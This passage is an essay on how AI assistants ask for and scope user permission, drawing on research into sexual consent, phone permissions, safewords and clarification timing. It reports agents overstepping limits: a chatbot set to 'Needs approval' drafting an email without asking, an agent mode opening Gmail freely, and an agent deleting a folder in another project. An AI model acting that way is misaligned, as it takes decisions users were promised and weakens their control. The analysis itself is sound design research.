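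Where possible, the assistant should ask about a whole plan instead of each action separately. For the inbox, it might propose to archive 900 receipts, unsubscribe from 12 mailing lists and permanently delete 340 newsletters. The user can see how the steps fit together and remove the deletion before any work begins. Zytko and Furlo's participants similarly asked for technology that brings up sexual expectations early, while people can still discuss them calmly.

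The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous steps in them, because Anthropic planted its commands in permission prompts, not in plans. A three-page plan could easily get the same reflexive yes as a prompt. A plan also can't cover what the assistant discovers later, so the assistant should ask again before a serious step that the plan didn't mention.

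Questions should state the consequence of saying yes. A prompt that shows only a technical command leaves the user to work out what it will do, and many users can't. "Permanently delete 340 newsletters? You won't be able to recover them" makes the consequence clear, so the user's consent is better informed. Both FRIES and Im and colleagues' framework require informed consent. The assistant should also mention any uncertainty, for example that 12 of the messages might be receipts.

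Saying no should take no more effort than saying yes, in keeping with Im and colleagues' condition that consent be unburdensome. For the newsletters, an assistant could offer "delete", "archive instead" and "leave them" as equally prominent choices, then carry on with the rest of the inbox whichever the user picks. It should not propose the deletion again in different words unless something relevant has changed.

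When auto mode's check blocks an action in Claude Code, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Claude should respond at least as carefully when a user refuses, by looking for another approach that respects the refusal instead of trying to get around it.

### How agents currently ask for permission

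In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which they tested in late May and early June 2026. They found that the commercial agents tended towards the extremes of either frequent prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely see or control.

| Agent | How it handled permission | Main problem for the user |
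|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved its own actions without notice |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | It often asked before acting | The app offered no way to revoke access to a folder within a session |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | It asked about every action that required permission | Users could not approve actions in advance |
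| ChatGPT in agent mode | It controlled a remote browser with no permission settings | It opened Gmail freely, although chat mode required approval for this |
| Codex, OpenAI's desktop agent | It asked by default, with automated review as an option | Users could not turn on the review for some tools and not others |

In one test of the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose the "Needs approval" setting, and the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The inference may have been reasonable, since a draft does little harm and is easy to delete. The problem was that the setting led users to expect they would decide. If an assistant sometimes infers permission under a setting called "Needs approval", users can't know which actions they have approved.

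The commercial agents were better than most of the research proposals at letting users change permissions later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed. The proposals did more to reduce the number of decisions users had to make, and 12 of them tried to spare users from specifying permissions in detail. Of these 12, six accepted rules in ordinary language, five predicted permissions from the context, and one, Wu and colleagues' system, learned from a person's earlier decisions.

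Twelve proposals also enforced permissions deterministically, so the same rule always gives the same result in the same situation, without relying on a model's judgement. Eleven expressed their rules in a formal language that a computer can check for consistency. None offered both safeguards while requiring little effort from the user. A user who says "never delete anything from my sister" might therefore have to choose between a system that accepts the rule in those words and one that can reliably enforce it.

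Michael and Roesner could test the commercial products only from the outside, and the products have changed since. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its main paid plans. This should reduce approval fatigue, but it moves more decisions to a model whose reasoning users rarely see. Michael and Roesner argue that an agent must be open about when and how it uses a model to decide on permissions. For the inbox, the agent could keep a short record of which actions the user approved and which the check allowed, and let the user undo the latter.

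## How far one yes extends

A user may let an assistant delete a batch of newsletters on Monday and find on Friday that it has deleted another batch without asking. The assistant has treated Monday's answer as one-time consent, a single yes that covers later acts or occasions. Under the FRIES model, consent is specific to the circumstance, so Monday's yes would not cover Friday's deletion. But an assistant that forgot every answer would have to ask the same question each week, and people who answer many permission prompts stop reading them. Similarly, partners who have slept together many times seldom discuss consent as if they had just met.

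### Sexual precedent

According to sexual precedent theory, people treat consensual sex on one occasion as implying consent to sex with the same person later. Once they assume this, they may pay less attention to what the partner says or does.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Blurred Concepts of Consent* describes an experiment that Humphreys published in 2007. More than 400 students read about Kevin and Lisa, who are watching a film on television when Kevin initiates sex. Lisa's response is nonverbal and ambiguous. Every student read the same description of her behaviour, but some learned that the couple were on a first date, others that they had been dating for three months, and others that they had been married for two years. Students who read about the established couples were more likely to find Kevin's behaviour acceptable and to say it was okay to assume consent.

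Some of this is sound reasoning about probability. Suppose Lisa is twice as likely to behave this way if she is willing as if she is not. An observer who thought she had a 30% chance of being willing on a first date should now put it at 46%. If the observer started at 70% for a married couple, the same behaviour should raise the figure to 82%. But the students also agreed that Kevin could assume consent, which doesn't follow. At 82%, Lisa is still unwilling nearly one time in five, and Kevin can't tell from their marriage whether tonight is one of those times.

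Willis and Jozkowski (2019), in *Sexual precedent's effect on sexual consent communication*, looked for the same effect in people's own relationships. For 30 days, 84 people kept a daily record of their sexual activity. According to Anyadike-Danes and colleagues, participants rated how consensual the day's sexual acts had been, and those who rated them consensual then described "what was said, done, or felt" to justify the rating.

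The more sexual history participants had with a partner, the less likely they were to mention communication, up to a total of about 575 previous sexual behaviours. Beyond that point, the likelihood rose again. Willis's In-Mind article *Nuances of sexual consent* adds that people in new relationships relied only on what someone had said or done. Soon after the first time, they began to shift gradually towards relying on routine, emotions and relationship status.

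The rise after 575 encounters is less certain than the fall before it (p = 0.028 versus 0.003). The diary covered 30 days, so the curve mostly compares different people rather than following the same people from their first encounter to their 575th. People with very long histories may always have talked more, and may have stayed together partly for that reason. Participants also reported their own reasons, so they may have left out a familiar signal because it seemed too obvious to write down.

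Later summaries of the study disagree, though each fits one side of the curve. Willis and colleagues wrote in their study of couples that people with more shared history relied less on active signals. In their paper on how consent varies within one person, Willis and colleagues wrote that such people relied relatively more on those signals.

### What long-term partners do

Earlier surveys that Willis and colleagues cite found that committed partners use verbal consent signals more than casual partners do, which suggests that precedent doesn't replace communication. Committed partners may feel more comfortable speaking, or may worry less about rejection. This doesn't contradict the diary study, because someone can regularly ask "do you want to?" and still say "we love each other" when a researcher asks how they could tell their partner consented.

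The 37 couples in the study by Willis and colleagues, who had been together for a little over three years on average, seem to have relied on both the facts of their relationship and explicit words. The researchers gave participants a list of 12 such facts, such as "We have had sex before", and asked which had shown them that their partner was willing the last time they had intercourse. For ten of the 12 facts, at least 87.5% of participants said yes. Most of the same people had also used explicit words.

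Participants who had been with their partners longer were less likely to say they had simply let sex happen. When participants described their usual habits, four of the 16 who had been together for less than a year said that sex "just happens", compared with none of the 16 who had been together for more than five years.

People in longer relationships were no better at recognising which signals their partner had used. They also reported somewhat less arousal and less desire for the act. These are small correlations in a sample of 56, but they don't support the idea that a long history makes it safe to stop checking.

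Willis's article for In-Mind reports that people's feelings of consent are more likely to change from one encounter to the next than to stay stable. It also reports that people who agree to unwanted sex with an established partner tend to do it to please the partner or to stop the partner's nagging, while with someone new the main reason is being drunk. A long history with someone can therefore make it easier to get their agreement without making them more willing.

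PsyPost's *New study challenges the idea that sexual consent is widely misinterpreted* describes a newer, more reassuring study by Shi and Impett. The mixed-gender couples they studied in China may read each other more accurately than theories of miscommunication assume. Underestimating a partner's willingness was sometimes linked to greater satisfaction for the partner. But people who overestimated it were more sexually satisfied themselves, so they may have little reason to notice their mistake.

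An assistant can likewise use a user's history to estimate what they want, but the estimate isn't new permission. It can also agree with the user early in their work together on how to handle permission. Participants in the study by Edwards and colleagues thought that the way a couple first dealt with consent had lasting effects on the relationship. In its first week managing an inbox, an assistant could ask whether approval to archive one shop's newsletters should also cover those that arrive the next week.

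According to research that Beres (2014) cites, men may be more likely than women to think of consent as a single event. Medical ethics generally treats it as a process. A signed form records a conversation in which the doctor explains the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. The patient can still ask questions or withdraw after signing, and the signature covers only the procedure they discussed. A surgeon who finds a second problem that can safely wait should normally let the patient wake up and decide.

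### What phone users wanted after the first yes

Phone makers made precedent the rule for app permissions. Under ask-on-first-use, the phone asks the user the first time an app requests a type of data, such as location, and applies that answer to all the app's later requests for it. iPhones already worked this way when Android still asked people to accept a whole list of permissions before installing an app. Android switched with version 6.

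Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified Android phones to use for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, three-quarters of them made when the user had no sign that the app was running. Requests involving the most sensitive permissions, such as reading text messages or location, came about every 20 seconds, which was too often to ask the user about each one.

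At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots taken when an app had made a sensitive request and said whether they would have blocked the request. They would have blocked 29% of the requests from apps they could see or otherwise tell were running, and 43% of those from apps running out of sight. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Someone who agrees to share their location with a map app while looking at the map may not be agreeing to let the app check it at midnight.

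A larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), followed 131 people for about a month. Roughly once a day, participants answered a phone prompt about whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The researchers compared each person's first answer about an app and a type of data with that person's later answers about the same pair.

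For the median participant, the first answer matched later ones about 84% of the time. Participants wanted to deny 60% of all requests, so a phone that always refused would have matched that share of their answers. Android's older policy, which allowed everything after installation, matched only 25% of answers for the median participant.

The 84% figure combines two different groups. Just over half of the participants either allowed at least 90% of requests or refused at least 90%, whatever the circumstances. Their first answer matched later ones 93% of the time, as expected from people who nearly always say the same thing. The other 47% varied their answers with the context, and their first answer matched later ones only 64% of the time.

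Asking this second group more specific questions did not help much. They cared whether an app was visible, but a policy that asked separately about visible and hidden apps still matched their wishes only 64% of the time, and it needed more prompts. Wijesekera and colleagues did better with a model based on how often each person had refused similar requests, but it was still right only 75% of the time for this group.

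In practice, ask-on-first-use probably does worse than these figures suggest, because they cover only requests that would have revealed sensitive data. A phone of that period could show its one prompt when an app made a harmless check, then apply the user's answer when the app later requested their actual location.

Under the ask-or-act rule in the earlier email example, an assistant could archive a message without asking if it was more than 80% sure that the user wanted this. If an old yes about archiving were right 84% of the time, the assistant could rely on it, but it should ask again for a user whose old answers held only 64% of the time. Both figures are well below the 99.8% that the example required for permanent deletion.

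### Standing permissions in Claude Code

A standing permission is a saved rule that lets an assistant take a class of actions without asking again. The user chooses to extend this yes, unlike when a phone reuses an old answer. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing it to run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

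Many of the rules allow far more than they seem to. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program also lets it delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command. It says that 43% have such rules and another 5% allow every command outright. If those are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed every command.

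These figures don't show that the users were reckless. Some may have been working on disposable machines where a mistake does no harm, and a person who clicked "don't ask again" once counts the same as one who does it daily. But someone tired of prompts has an obvious reason to write a rule that is too broad, since a narrow one stops fewer prompts.

Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip its automated check. It keeps them saved, though, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer could write such a rule in March, forget about it, and unknowingly reactivate it in October by leaving auto mode.

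### Three attempts at a better-fitting yes

To avoid both asking every time and allowing everything, researchers have tried learning a person's preferences from a few answers and applying them to new cases. Wu and colleagues, whose system predicted people's data-sharing decisions, let participants choose between always sharing a piece of data, sharing it this time, withholding it this time, and never sharing it.

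Participants' answers were fairly consistent, both within and across subjects. About 85% were willing to share either all or none of the data requested for entertainment and smart-home tasks, compared with 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. Across subjects, 46% allowed a similar share of requests in every one. These results support some inference about users' boundaries, particularly on low-risk matters such as taste in music.

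Even within one subject, the source of the data mattered. For travel tasks, 44% of answers let an agent always share data with a calendar tool, but only 18% did so for cloud storage, where the data included passport scans. An assistant that learned "this user shares travel details" would be generalizing too far.

Wu and colleagues also measured the system's 85.1% accuracy only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, more than half of the answers were requests for the agent to check again next time, so the test left out the cases that people were not ready to settle. Guessing yes every time would have been right for 69% of the answers tested, because that share were "always share". The system's accuracy was 49% for one participant, who shared freely about travel, health and the home but not about money, shopping or social life.

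Another approach is to let users choose how much a yes covers. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, give the example of an agent about to email a financial report. An ordinary prompt offers "allow" or "always allow", and "always allow" covers every future email, with any attachment, to anyone. Their system, Conleash, lets the user limit the permission to certain files and recipients.

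Conleash describes each action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. A language model writes this description, and fixed rules compare it with what the user has already approved. Conleash runs the action without a prompt if it falls within those limits and otherwise asks the user.

Li and colleagues had 16 people try both kinds of prompt on different tasks. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The lasting permissions they gave with Conleash then covered 41.9% of the agent's actions. Fifteen of the 16 preferred Conleash. People seem more willing to give lasting permission when they can limit it.

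The comparison doesn't show whether the limits participants chose matched what they wanted. Before the study, only three of the 16 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. When an agent crosses a limit, a new prompt protects the user only if they read it.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and identified 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval. An "always allow" for the whole tool caught none of them, because it approves every use of that tool. Conleash caught 278. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, because it checks for dangerous actions rather than departures from what the user approved. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation. The researchers used Conleash's own categories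 to decide which actions went beyond an approval, which favours Conleash, and the developers may have wanted some of those actions.

Users can also write their rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on. The third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

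| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The participants who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Their rules were rarely the cause, since 114 of the 140 only required the assistant to ask first. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group when the assistant asked. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from automated review was not.

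The approval rate may have been higher partly because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, and the people who did see prompts were probably more permissive. But this can't explain why more unrequested actions went ahead in the group as a whole. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan could not test this. Participants also had little reason to be careful, because the money and messages were imaginary.

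Participants may have chosen "ask" so often because the categories were too broad. "Delete something" covers both an expired discount code and a letter from a relative, and few people would want the same rule for both. Only ten of the 140 rules in Yan's study were "allow", whereas people using Conleash gave lasting permission in nearly half of their decisions. The two studies differed in many ways, but people may find it easier to set a limit when looking at a particular file than for a whole category in advance. But breadth doesn't fully explain the preference for "ask". Every action involving private information in Yan's study was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

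### Setting the limits of a yes

A yes meant to cover more than one act needs four limits. The table applies them to the example of a user who is tired of newsletters.

| Limit | Too broad | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Which action | "Deal with my newsletters" | Archive them, and ask before deleting any |
| Which data | Anything that looks like a newsletter | Mailings from 12 named shops |
| How long | Until the user finds the setting | Six months, then ask again |
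| What cancels it | Only the user switching it off | Also a complaint, or a change in what the shops send |

The assistant should read a yes narrowly at first, then offer to widen it. If a user has approved archiving for the same shop three weeks in a row, the assistant could propose a rule for that shop, as Yan suggests for repeated approvals of messages to one recipient. It should not adopt the rule on its own, because the user may have approved the third request without reading it.

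How long a yes should last depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose that the user meant the original yes, and let *h* be the chance in any month that they change their mind. After *t* months, the chance that they still agree is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Under the ask-or-act rule, the assistant can keep relying on the old answer while:

(1 − *h*)^*t* > 1 − *c*/*L*

Here *c* is again the burden of a question and *L* the loss from an unwanted action. If *h* is 2%, the chance that a yes still holds falls below 0.8, the threshold for archiving, after about 11 months. It falls below 0.998, the threshold for permanent deletion, after about three days. A user can reasonably let an assistant archive newsletters for most of a year after one yes, but the assistant should hardly ever permanently delete anything based on an old answer.

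People don't change their minds at a steady rate. A shop might start sending receipts from the address it used for advertising, or the user might get into a dispute with the shop and need every message. The assistant should treat such events as cancelling the permission, even if the permission has months left to run. It should do the same if the user moves an archived newsletter back to the inbox, at least for that shop, until the assistant has asked what the user wants.

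Users also need an easy way to cancel a permission, and the cancellation has to apply to work already under way. They can't cancel a rule they have forgotten, so the assistant should mention the rule whenever it relies on it. A short note would do, such as "Archived 14 newsletters under the rule you set in March", with one button to undo the archiving and another to end the rule.

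## Noticing when willingness changes during an interaction

A standing permission may go out of date over months, but people also change their minds within an hour. Someone can lose interest in sex partway through, or in a project while the assistant is still working on it. The other party has to notice, often from small signals and while busy with something else.

Most consent surveys are a poor tool for studying how willingness changes during an encounter because they ask about it after it is over. Knowing how the encounter ended may change how people remember its beginning.

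### One encounter, judged twice

In *Momentary versus Retrospective Sexual Consent Perceptions*, Willis and Jozkowski (2021) used a staggered vignette, a story that readers receive in pieces. Over 11 scenes, a woman and a man go from flirting in public to having sex in private. After each scene, 962 people rated how willing each character would be to do various things, from making out to anal sex. The seven-point scale ran from "definitely not" to "definitely", and the researchers took a reader's first "yes" or "definitely" as the moment of perceived willingness. After the last scene, readers picked the scene at which each character had first been willing.

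Willis and Jozkowski expected hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe they saw it coming. With that bias, readers who knew that Kim and Mike had sex would place the pair's willingness at an earlier scene than they had while reading. This happened only for making out. Readers placed willingness for everything more intimate at a later scene. The figures below are average scene numbers.

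| Act | Woman, in the moment | Woman, in hindsight | Man, in the moment | Man, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making out | 3.35 | 2.92 | 3.12 | 2.70 |
| Genital touching | 4.74 | 5.14 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| Oral sex | 5.84 | 6.90 | 5.57 | 6.61 |
| Vaginal sex | 6.15 | 7.59 | 5.80 | 7.12 |

Halfway through the story, 61.5% of readers had judged at least one character willing to have vaginal sex, but looking back, only 42.7% placed it that early.

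People therefore seem to infer willingness from weaker evidence than they later cite. A man might decide during a kiss that a woman wants to have sex, and afterwards explain that he knew because she handed him a condom, even though she did so after he had made up his mind. For this reason, surveys that ask people how they knew their partner was willing probably overstate the role of explicit signals, as does the study of couples in which most participants recalled using explicit words.

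Willis and Jozkowski offer two explanations. Stronger signals late in the story may have made readers forget the earlier ones, or readers may have given the more respectable answer once they had time to reflect. Many of the readers were students, who may have had lessons on affirmative consent.

The wording of the questions could also account for part of the gap. During the story, readers judged whether a character "would be willing", which is a forecast. Afterwards, they chose the point when the character was willing. A reader at scene six could predict that Kim would want sex later that night and still think she didn't want it yet. The scoring also counted a reader's first "yes" even if that reader became doubtful a scene later, which makes the judgements made during the story look earlier.

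An assistant can similarly confuse what a user will want with what the user wants now. It may correctly predict that a user will want old newsletters deleted by the end of the week, but the user may not be ready to delete them yet.

Knowing the outcome can also change how people interpret a signal. In an earlier study, Jozkowski read 20 people a five-part story that ended in sexual assault. The participants first took some of the early behaviour as a sign of willingness. Once they knew the ending, they used the same behaviour to argue that the encounter had not been consensual, and they also blamed the victim.

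The larger experiment has limits. About 81% of the readers were university students, 72% were women, and all of them judged variants of one story. They also had nothing at stake, unlike someone who wants the answer to be yes.

### How small signals add up

Willis and Jozkowski (2021), in *Sexual Consent Perceptions of a Fictional Vignette*, analysed ratings that 1,218 readers gave after each scene, which show which signals shifted their ratings most. Nearly a third of the readers were not students. The averages below combine both characters and all five acts, on a scale where 4 means "not sure" and 6 means "yes".

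| Scene | New signal | Average rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Getting along | 3.71 | |
| 2 | Flirtatious touching | 4.30 | +0.59 |
| 3 | Moving somewhere private | 4.82 | +0.52 |
| 4 | Legs touching | 4.92 | +0.10 |
| 5 | Holding hands | 5.14 | +0.22 |
| 6 | Making out | 5.53 | +0.39 |
| 7 | Taking off shirts, moving to the bedroom | 5.88 | +0.35 |
| 8 | Taking off trousers | 5.98 | +0.10 |
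| 9 | Lifting the hips to help remove underwear | 6.10 | +0.12 |
| 10 | Oral sex | 6.28 | +0.18 |
| 11 | Putting on a condom, starting sex | 6.39 | +0.11 |

Flirtatious touching and the move to a private place accounted for about 40% of the total rise, although both came well before any sexual act. The explicit signals near the end added little because most readers had already decided.

Willis and Jozkowski fitted a growth curve, which describes each person's ratings by a starting point, a slope and a bend. With *t* as the number of scenes since the first, the average curve was roughly:

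rating = 3.87 + 0.42*t* − 0.02*t*²

The negative last term means that each new signal adds less than the one before. This may be partly because a reader who has already answered "definitely" can't go any higher on the scale. The curve fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards, so the averages in the table are a better guide than the formula.

Readers did not assume that a character who agreed to one act was willing to do everything. Even at the end of the story, they were reluctant to assume that either character was willing to have anal sex. At first, readers saw the woman as less willing than the man, and students were more cautious than other readers, but both gaps closed as the story went on. If one character accepted a drink in the first scene, readers saw slightly more willingness for a few scenes.

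Male and female readers gave similar ratings, whereas in many of the overperception studies their ratings differed. Willis and Jozkowski suggest that the story left little room for disagreement, since both characters took the initiative and neither showed any discomfort. If so, men and women may differ mainly when the signals are mixed.

The lack of any discomfort in the story is also the main weakness of both experiments for this topic, because willingness only grows. The results show how readers gradually come to believe that someone is willing, but not whether they would stop believing it if a character hesitated.

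Probability theory gives some idea of how an observer should weigh changing signals. If a person seems 30% likely to be willing and then gives five independent signals, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a willing person as from an unwilling one, the probability that they are willing rises to about 76%. If they then do something that is ten times as likely to come from an unwilling person, such as moving the other's hand away, it falls to about 25%, below the initial 30%. An observer who just counts five good signs against one bad one will continue when they should stop.

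The calculation requires the five signals to be independent, and they often aren't. Holding hands adds little evidence about two people who are already sitting with their legs touching. A user's approvals are even less independent. Twenty quick approvals of archived newsletters may reflect a single decision to trust the assistant or to stop reading. If the user then writes "wait, what was that one?", the assistant should give that message far more weight than a single approval.

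### The same person on different days

A person's signals are easier to interpret when compared with their usual behaviour, provided they behave fairly consistently. Willis and colleagues tested this by studying how consent varies within one person. For 28 days in April and May 2020, an app asked 113 people three times a day whether they had been sexually active since the last survey. If they had, they rated from 0 to 10 how willing they had felt and how actively they had signalled it. They reported on 1,189 encounters.

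The researchers then split the variation in these ratings into differences between people, such as one person usually signalling more than another, and differences between the same person's encounters. Differences between encounters made up about 55% of the variation in felt willingness and 72.5% of the variation in signalling. For straightforward signals alone, the figure was 81%.

People felt more willing and signalled more actively in encounters that included more intimate acts. Gender, age, ethnicity and length of relationship predicted neither rating. What two people are doing in the current encounter may therefore be a more useful guide than their background or how long they have been together.

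Signalling was also only weakly correlated with willingness from one encounter to the next (0.12). This is partly because willingness rarely dropped far, averaging 8.7 out of 10, so there was little variation for signals to reflect. Still, a partner who is quieter than usual may be just as willing as ever, and willingness may fall without any change in signalling.

Some of the variation within one person will be noise, since nobody uses a rating scale with perfect consistency. All the participants were in committed relationships, because the pandemic had made other sexual contact difficult. They gave one set of ratings per survey, so the study measured changes between encounters but not within them.

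### Signals agreed in advance

If ordinary signals are this unreliable, people can agree on better ones before they start. Engineers have found a need for such signals in mediated social touch, in which a device transmits a stroke or a squeeze to someone elsewhere. In *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (2026), haptics researchers and other experts worried about harassment because the technology removes the cues people use to negotiate touch in person. But asking someone to approve each touch in advance would destroy its spontaneity.

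People who practise BDSM (bondage, domination, submission and sadomasochism) have more experience with the problem. A cry or a struggle may be part of the scene, so they need other signals to show that someone really wants to slow down or stop. Strengers and colleagues gathered several of these practices into a design process they call TEASE, after the initials of its five parts. The right-hand column adapts them to an assistant.

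| Part of TEASE | In erotic play | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | "Green" means carry on, "yellow" means slow down or change something, and "red" means stop | "Slow down" makes the assistant finish the current step, show its work and start nothing new |
| Establish ongoing dialogue | Partners keep talking before, during and after | Short reports at natural breaks, and a question when something important changes |
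| Aftercare | Partners look after each other and talk about how it went | A review of what the assistant did, with a way to undo it |
| Safewords | A word agreed beforehand ends the scene | One command halts all work |
| Explicate soft and hard limits | A hard limit rules an act out, while a soft limit allows it only with care or on conditions | "Never delete my sister's mail" is hard, and "show me messages before you send them" is soft |

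TEASE is a guideline with example scenarios, so it doesn't show that the practices work in software. According to Nickels, Sadowski and Strengers wanted to redesign products such as smart fridges and voice assistants in this way.

"Yellow" may be the most useful of the five for an assistant. A permission prompt usually offers only yes and no, and a user who is slightly uneasy has little reason to choose no and lose the work. They give up less by saying "yellow", so they are likely to say it sooner.

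Such habits may also make it easier to speak up. Some participants in Edwards and colleagues' study were more comfortable stopping sex or voicing concerns in relationships where talking about consent was already normal. Compared with the sexual majority, BDSM practitioners in Harris and colleagues' study saw consent discussions as more common in their social circles and less disruptive during sex. However, the groups did not clearly differ in whether they had discussed consent with their most recent new partner. The BDSM group had discussed it more in three of five follow-up analyses, and the result depended on which other factors the researchers controlled for.

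### How well safewords work

*How safe is BDSM?*, a review of deaths during BDSM play, describes a safeword as a prearranged word or gesture. It is typically a non-sexual word, according to GCN's *How members of Ireland's BDSM community practice enthusiastic consent*, and either partner can use it to stop the action at once. Agreeing on such a word beforehand makes it hard to mistake for anything else, but doesn't guarantee that the partner will obey it.

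The best available figures come from the National Coalition for Sexual Freedom (NCSF), an American advocacy group. In NCSF's *Consent Counts Survey* (2019), 30.1% of 4,115 respondents said someone had violated a limit they had negotiated, and about 15% of 4,110 said a partner had ignored a safeword or safe sign. NCSF's *Consent Violations* describes a 2014 survey in which 29% of 4,503 people reported a violated limit, a violated safeword or both. *Consent Standards in the Kink Communities* (2019) gives the rates by gender as 31% for women, 13% for men and 32% for transgender people. *Sexual Violence and Nonconsensual Experiences Among Alt-Sex Communities' Members* reported a 26% rate of consent violations in these communities, based on 2,996 adults from several countries.

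People reported violated limits twice as often as ignored safewords. A safeword spoken in the moment may be harder to ignore than a limit discussed earlier in the evening. But some people may also have had a limit violated without using their safeword, and those cases wouldn't count as ignored safewords even though the safeword failed to protect them.

None of these surveys can show how often safewords fail. They record only whether something has ever happened, so one incident in 20 years counts the same as one a month. They also don't count the times a safeword worked, and respondents who had never needed one make the 15% look better than it is. Dunkley and Brotto (2019) warn that volunteers for BDSM research may be better adjusted than other practitioners, that people who behave harmfully may stay away or answer untruthfully, and that the researchers tend to be advocates of BDSM.

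A safeword also fails if the person is unable or unwilling to say it, as a frightened or unconscious person may be. In nine of the fatal cases in *How safe is BDSM?*, neither partner was a novice. In three cases, the partners had discussed resuscitation beforehand, and the surviving partner tried it without success.

Others realise only later that they wanted to stop. *CONSENT!*, a community study of the Dutch scene, found that many practitioners had been in scenes that they later thought had gone too far, though they did not always regard this as abuse. Willis and Jozkowski similarly speculate that people may stay in an unwanted encounter because it seems acceptable at the time, and recognise the problem afterwards.

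Relying on a safeword alone would bring back the standard that affirmative consent replaced, in which the least comfortable person has to speak up to stop the interaction. Check-ins shift some of that responsibility to the other partner, who asks whether to continue.

Both partners also have to know the system. Fanghanel (2025), in *Queerying Consent*, points out that BDSM depends on everyone involved recognising it as BDSM. A pause command doesn't help a user who has never heard of it, so an assistant should mention it at the start of a long task.

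### When a clarification still helps

When an assistant checks in with a user during a task, it may ask too early, about something it was about to find out for itself, or too late, after it has already caused harm.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) measured how the value of a clarification changes as an agent works. The researchers used 84 versions of tasks, each missing a piece of information such as the goal, the source of the input data or a rule to follow. Agents running on four models could not ask for the missing piece, but received it at a set moment in a message that read as though the user had just remembered it. The researchers first counted how many actions each model needed with full instructions, then sent the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number.

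Each agent had three attempts. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, for two of the three sets of tasks.

| Missing information and type of task | Full instructions | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, using online tools | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, using online tools | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
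| Goal, repairing code | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, repairing code | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while clarifying the input stays useful until about 50%. The top row fits the first claim. An agent that learned the goal at 10% did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but an agent that learned it at 70% did about as well as one that was never told.

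Their explanation is that an agent commits itself as it works. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of its actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing information, and *V*(0) the value of having that information at the start. If the agent can't undo those actions, a clarification at time *t* is worth at most:

*V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

If 60% of the actions depended on a guess, the answer has at most 40% of its original value. The value of clarifying a goal should fall faster than the value of clarifying an input, because a wrong goal affects nearly everything the agent does, while a wrong input affects only the steps that use it.

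The headline claim is stronger than the data support. With the code repairs, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. With the online tools, both types of clarification lost about three-quarters of their value between 10% and 30% of the way through. The benefit of knowing the goal fell from 0.38 to 0.10, and the benefit of knowing the input fell from 0.13 to 0.03. The remaining 0.03 is roughly one case in 28, which is weak evidence that the input was still worth clarifying at the halfway point.

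The paper's summary also states that any clarification after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than none. That clearly happened in the online tool tasks when agents received clarifications about inputs 90% of the way through, but late clarifications of goals and inputs improved every code repair measure in the table. The third set of tasks, simulated office work, was so hard that agents with full instructions succeeded at most 29% of the time, so it provides little evidence about timing. The results do show that knowing the goal at the start can help a great deal, and that early answers generally help more than late ones.

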